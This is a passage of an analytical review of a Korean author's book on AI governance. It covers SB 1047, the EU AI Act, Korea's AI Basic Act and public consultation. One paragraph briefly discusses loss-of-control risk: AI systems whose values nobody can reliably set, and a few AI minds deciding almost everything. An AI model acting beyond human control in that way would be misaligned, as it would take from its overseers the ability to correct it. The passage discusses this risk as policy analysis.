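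A passage on page 347 supports the same conclusion if we correct for a probable translation error. Park notes that AI companies talk about regulation but resist taking on its burdens, and he probably then suspects that they know of a real danger. In the English version he speculates that they are unaware of any, which doesn't fit his next sentence. There he quotes a letter from Geoffrey Hinton and others arguing that companies would happily accept responsibility for the risks if these were science fiction. A Korean writer who wonders whether something "isn't" so usually suspects that it is, and the translation software probably reversed this meaning. Park's inference is still weak, because a company may resist liability to avoid expensive lawsuits even if it thinks disaster very unlikely.

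When Park discusses the danger in these passages, however, he always returns to the conduct of companies, asking who decides, who pays, and who may be hiding something. Loss of control is a different problem. An elected government could build a system it couldn't control, and sharing power more widely wouldn't help unless somebody also solved the technical problem. No heading in the 2025 edition mentions that problem. On the available evidence, Park accepts that AI could be catastrophic but treats that risk mainly as a question of power.

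Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, connects the two more closely. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best models. About ten AI minds would then decide almost everything. Park would recognise the worry, but Kokotajlo adds that nobody can currently choose those minds' values, because nobody knows how to set them reliably. If he is right, Park overestimates the super-elite, who could monopolise the technology and still fail to put their own ideas into it.

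The Korean columnist Lee Kwang-suk (2026), in *인류 파멸이 정녕 걱정되면 당신들 AI 권력부터 나눠라*, goes further than Park in the other direction. He wrote after a month of public warnings about extinction from AI researchers and executives. Lee doesn't dismiss their warnings, but he argues that talk of apocalypse hides lost jobs, data centres' use of water and electricity, and the concentration of wealth. He also sees the safety camp and the accelerators as rivals for the same power, which is close to Park's reason for treating them together. Lee wants companies to disclose their training data. That would address Park's complaint about OpenAI, but it wouldn't show anyone how to control a model.

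Park continues with this subject in the 2026 edition. According to Kim Ik-hyun, Park examines the intellectual backgrounds of the leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and asks where their worldviews could become dangerous.

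## Did his position on regulation change, and what has Korea done since?

Park argues for binding rules in the 2025 edition, and nothing published from the 2023 edition suggests that he ever opposed them. The rules changed more than his position did. In mid-2023 he had mostly voluntary principles and draft laws to write about. By September 2024 the EU had a law in force, and California's legislature had passed a safety bill over the objections of much of the industry.

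### What is new in the chapter on rules

Lecture 5 of the 2025 edition covers ethics and legislation. The dates of the items in it help show what Park must have added after the 2023 edition.

| Item | What it was | What happened between the editions |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risk, from a conference in California | Little |
| Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2020 | The Vatican's six principles, which Microsoft and IBM signed | More religious leaders signed |
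| US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | A bill to make large companies assess automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans | Its sponsors introduced a new version; Congress didn't pass it |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | An appeal to stop training the largest models for six months | No leading laboratory announced a pause |
| EU AI Act | A law whose duties grow with the risk of each use | The draft became law and entered into force on 1 August 2024 |
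| California's SB 1047 | A bill on the safety of the largest models | A senator introduced it in February 2024; the legislature passed it in August |

Only the passage on SB 1047 and anything on the EU law's final form are certainly new in the 2025 edition. Park may well have kept the American heading from the 2023 edition, because it names the 2022 bill. That bill had lapsed by January 2023, and its sponsors introduced a replacement that September, which someone starting from scratch in 2024 would probably have named instead.

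The chapter almost certainly grew. Its known extracts run from page 273 to page 363, a span of 91 pages. In the 2023 edition, everything after Lecture 2 took up at most 135 pages, so a chapter of this length would have left only 44 for the harms of AI, the advice to Korea and everything else.

On page 283 Park treats the pause letter as a sequel to Asilomar. The English version in Librairie Coréenne wrongly says the signatories gathered there again. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2017 conference, published the letter online. Its signatories, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks earlier. Even a signatory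 wasn't willing to stay out of the race, which is a better argument for binding rules than anything in the letter.

The EU law bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and puts heavy duties on others, such as software that selects job applicants. According to recur, Park uses the law to explain the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for companies following EU rules everywhere because a separate product for Europe would cost them more. recur comments that the effect would have been impossible without a system of public deliberation. The European Commission consulted widely, and received more than 1,200 responses to its white paper on AI in 2020. But Bradford attributes the effect largely to the size of the European market and the capacity of its regulators, so Korea could copy the consultation and still have little influence on what companies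 do elsewhere.

### Questions first, then policy

Park opens Lecture 5 with a procedure, before discussing any principle or law. In the German version, a ministry first publishes a green paper containing questions but no proposed answers. Unions, companies, researchers and members of the public respond. The ministry then sets out its policy in a white paper in light of their responses, and legislation follows.

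The best-known German case is Work 4.0, which is probably the one Park has in mind. In April 2015 the labour ministry asked how digital technology would change work and what people wanted from it. It took written submissions, held workshops and sent a film festival around the country to start local discussions. The ministry published a white paper in November 2016. Retraining was one of its themes, and since 2019 Germany has given more public support to employees whose jobs technology could replace.

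recur reports that Park is blunt on page 273 about how badly the Korean government handles green papers, and that he stresses public debate and democratic discussion. His complaint is about the order of events. If officials consult people only once a bill exists, people can object to its clauses but can no longer influence which problem it is meant to solve.

The difficulty is that Work 4.0 took 19 months to get from questions to policy. A similar exercise that began when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would have ended in October 2024, after OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. According to his publisher, Park says a month in AI feels like several years. He could answer that a green paper should ask about aims, such as who is liable when a hiring program discriminates, and that these change much more slowly than the models. This seems right for many of the harms in his Lecture 4,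 but it works less well for the most advanced models, where the government may not know what to ask.

### The fight over SB 1047

On page 347, Park comments that companies call for regulation but resist its burdens. He is discussing California's SB 1047. The sentence he quotes about science fiction comes from an August 2024 letter in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig urged the state's leaders to support the bill.

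State senator Scott Wiener wrote it for models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan and follow it;
- keep the ability to shut down every copy under their control;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure;
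- hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for a repeat violation.

Good evidence supports Park's charge. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within limits. All three then opposed or criticised a bill that would have turned much of this promise into law.

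Their side also had arguments beyond cost. OpenAI wanted Congress to set one national rule because a different law in each state would be hard to follow. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of the technology rather than the technology itself, as they do with electric motors. Li's objection is awkward for Park because he praises open models in Lecture 3.

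"The industry" was also divided. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Park's generalisation fits OpenAI, Google and Meta better than it fits the whole field.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, the day before Park's book came out. He objected that it covered models based only on their size and cost, when a small model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous. Park's own chapter on miniaturisation gives this objection some support, because if small models keep catching up with older large ones, more and more of the models the bill was meant to cover will fall below a fixed threshold. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

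### What he wants Korea to do

Lecture 6 moves from rules to national capacity. One of its headings is translated as a complaint about a society that doesn't define justice, probably because the translation software printed both meanings of the Korean word *jeongui* (정의), "definition" and "justice". "A society that doesn't define things" fits Park better, because it matches his criticism about green papers that Korea looks for answers before it has settled the question.

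His most specific advice concerns science. On pages 395 and 396 he writes that the United States, Germany and Britain attract talent because they have world-class universities and research institutes. Fewer than half of Korean universities, he says, have even one department in a basic science, and the best doctoral students now normally go abroad. He warns that the country could fall behind again if the government keeps the habits of a latecomer. This advice was timely because the government had cut its research budget for 2024 by about 15%.

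Canada has its own heading. Its government announced the first national AI strategy in 2017 and paid for research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto and for posts to keep leading researchers there. It also makes federal departments fill in a questionnaire before they automate a decision about people, and the score determines how much human review the system needs. Either policy would suit Park's argument. But Canada's experience also shows the limits of his advice on universities, because good universities can produce talent without being able to keep it. Hinton and his students did the work in Toronto that set off the current AI boom, and in 2013 Google bought the company they had founded.

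Park also describes the American project for a national AI research resource, which lends university researchers computing power, data and models they can't afford. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024. Korea has since planned a larger national computing centre, with targets of 15,000 advanced chips by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched*. The first target is slightly below the 16,000 chips Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so it wouldn't put Korea level with the leading companies, though it would be a lot for university laboratories. It is less clear how much of the centre's capacity they will get. To attract investors, the government raised the limit on private ownership from 49% to more than 70%.

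Ahn Cheol-soo, a conservative politician who founded a software company and sponsored early AI bills, draws the opposite lesson from Korea's position. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026), he agrees that the country is losing researchers. But he thinks a latecomer shouldn't adopt the leaders' strict rules, and wants Korea to build applications on other people's models, as it once built a successful word processor on foreign operating systems. Park would probably call that a latecomer's strategy. Ahn's argument is stronger on cost, but Park worries about what happens when the owners of those models change the terms.

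### Park's roles and the AI Basic Act

By July 2025, Park was heading both the Noksuh Forum and "Questions for All Q", according to The Asia Business Daily. "Questions for All Q" collected questions from the public for a green paper, so he was trying out the procedure he had recommended in the book, but for the Democratic Party rather than a ministry.

The National Assembly had meanwhile passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced, less than three months after the 2025 edition came out. It took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), explains that it applies both to companies that develop AI and to those that use it to provide products or services. They have four main duties:

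1. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and label what generative AI produces.
2. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce safety risks. The threshold is 10^26 operations in training, the same number as in SB 1047. Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10^25, so it would fall well below.
3. Companies with "high-impact" systems, meaning those that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, must manage the risks, protect users and publish how they do so.
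4. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

In the Ministry of Science and ICT's 2026 text of the Act, 17 of the 46 articles deal with developing AI and its industry, and six set out the duties of companies. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), Yang Seung-yeop describes the Act as a mixture of the European approach, which stresses rights, and the American one, which stresses growth, with more weight on growth.

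Enforcement has hardly started. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the government will impose no fines for at least a year after the start date, until January 2027 at the earliest. The maximum fine will then be 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU's maximum is €35 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. Lee also finds that officials still haven't said clearly which systems count as high-impact.

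Industry objects to the burden and the uncertainty. In April 2025 the chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, whose members include Naver, Kakao, Google and Meta, called for a three-year delay. He complained in The Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations* that a notice could spoil a beautiful video or take up ten seconds of a short voice clip. Ahn has since proposed a partial solution, in which developers would put a machine-readable mark in the file and platforms would add a visible label. Small companies have a stronger complaint, because they have the same duties as large ones but lack their lawyers. Lee cites a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98% didn't feel ready to comply.

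Civil society groups think the Act protects people too little. Lee's example is Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos of people into sexual ones. Under the Act, xAI would have had to label the pictures or pay a small fine, and the people in them would have got nothing. Under a separate law, those who make such images to distribute them face up to five years in prison, but that law is aimed at the user, not the company. In *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해* (2026), an interview with the news site Pressian, Jeon Chang-bae, who heads an AI ethics association, calls the penalties a slap on the wrist. He spoke after students had used AI to cheat in the national university entrance exam. He says the authorities had been warned repeatedly but produced countermeasures only a week before the exam.

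Both camps criticise the paperwork the rules require. *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), which Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar wrote for the American think tank ITIF, favours lighter rules and argues that the labels, the computing threshold and the high-impact category produce paperwork without making companies more accountable. Lee reports much the same criticism from those who want stricter rules, that companies must document their processes but nobody checks whether the resulting system is safe. The camps disagree over whether to replace the paperwork with stricter tests or with less regulation.

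Chang Yeo-kyeong of the Institute for Digital Rights makes the complaint closest to Park's. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* she says the science ministry excluded civil society from the law-making and never consulted the National Human Rights Commission, although the Act provides for assessments of AI's effect on basic rights. She compares the policy to Korea's growth model of the 1970s and 1980s, when the country imported foreign technology and human rights suffered. Ahn remembers the same process as too slow, since the first bills date from the previous parliament. Both can be right, because parties can argue over a law for years without consulting the public.

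The government has consulted more since then. It opened the draft detailed rules to comment for 40 days from November 2025, and Digital Today reports that the National AI Strategy Committee, the president's advisory body, met civic groups to hear their views on the Act. The committee now plans a prototype "AI Public Forum", according to Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026). Campaigners started their own AI Citizens' Forum in October 2026 to watch for monopoly and inequality, as ZDNet Korea reported in *AI시민포럼 공식 출범* (2026). These efforts resemble what Park recommends, but many people have long advocated public consultation, so the resemblance is not evidence that anyone took the idea from him. The efforts also began after the Act had passed and settled the main choices.
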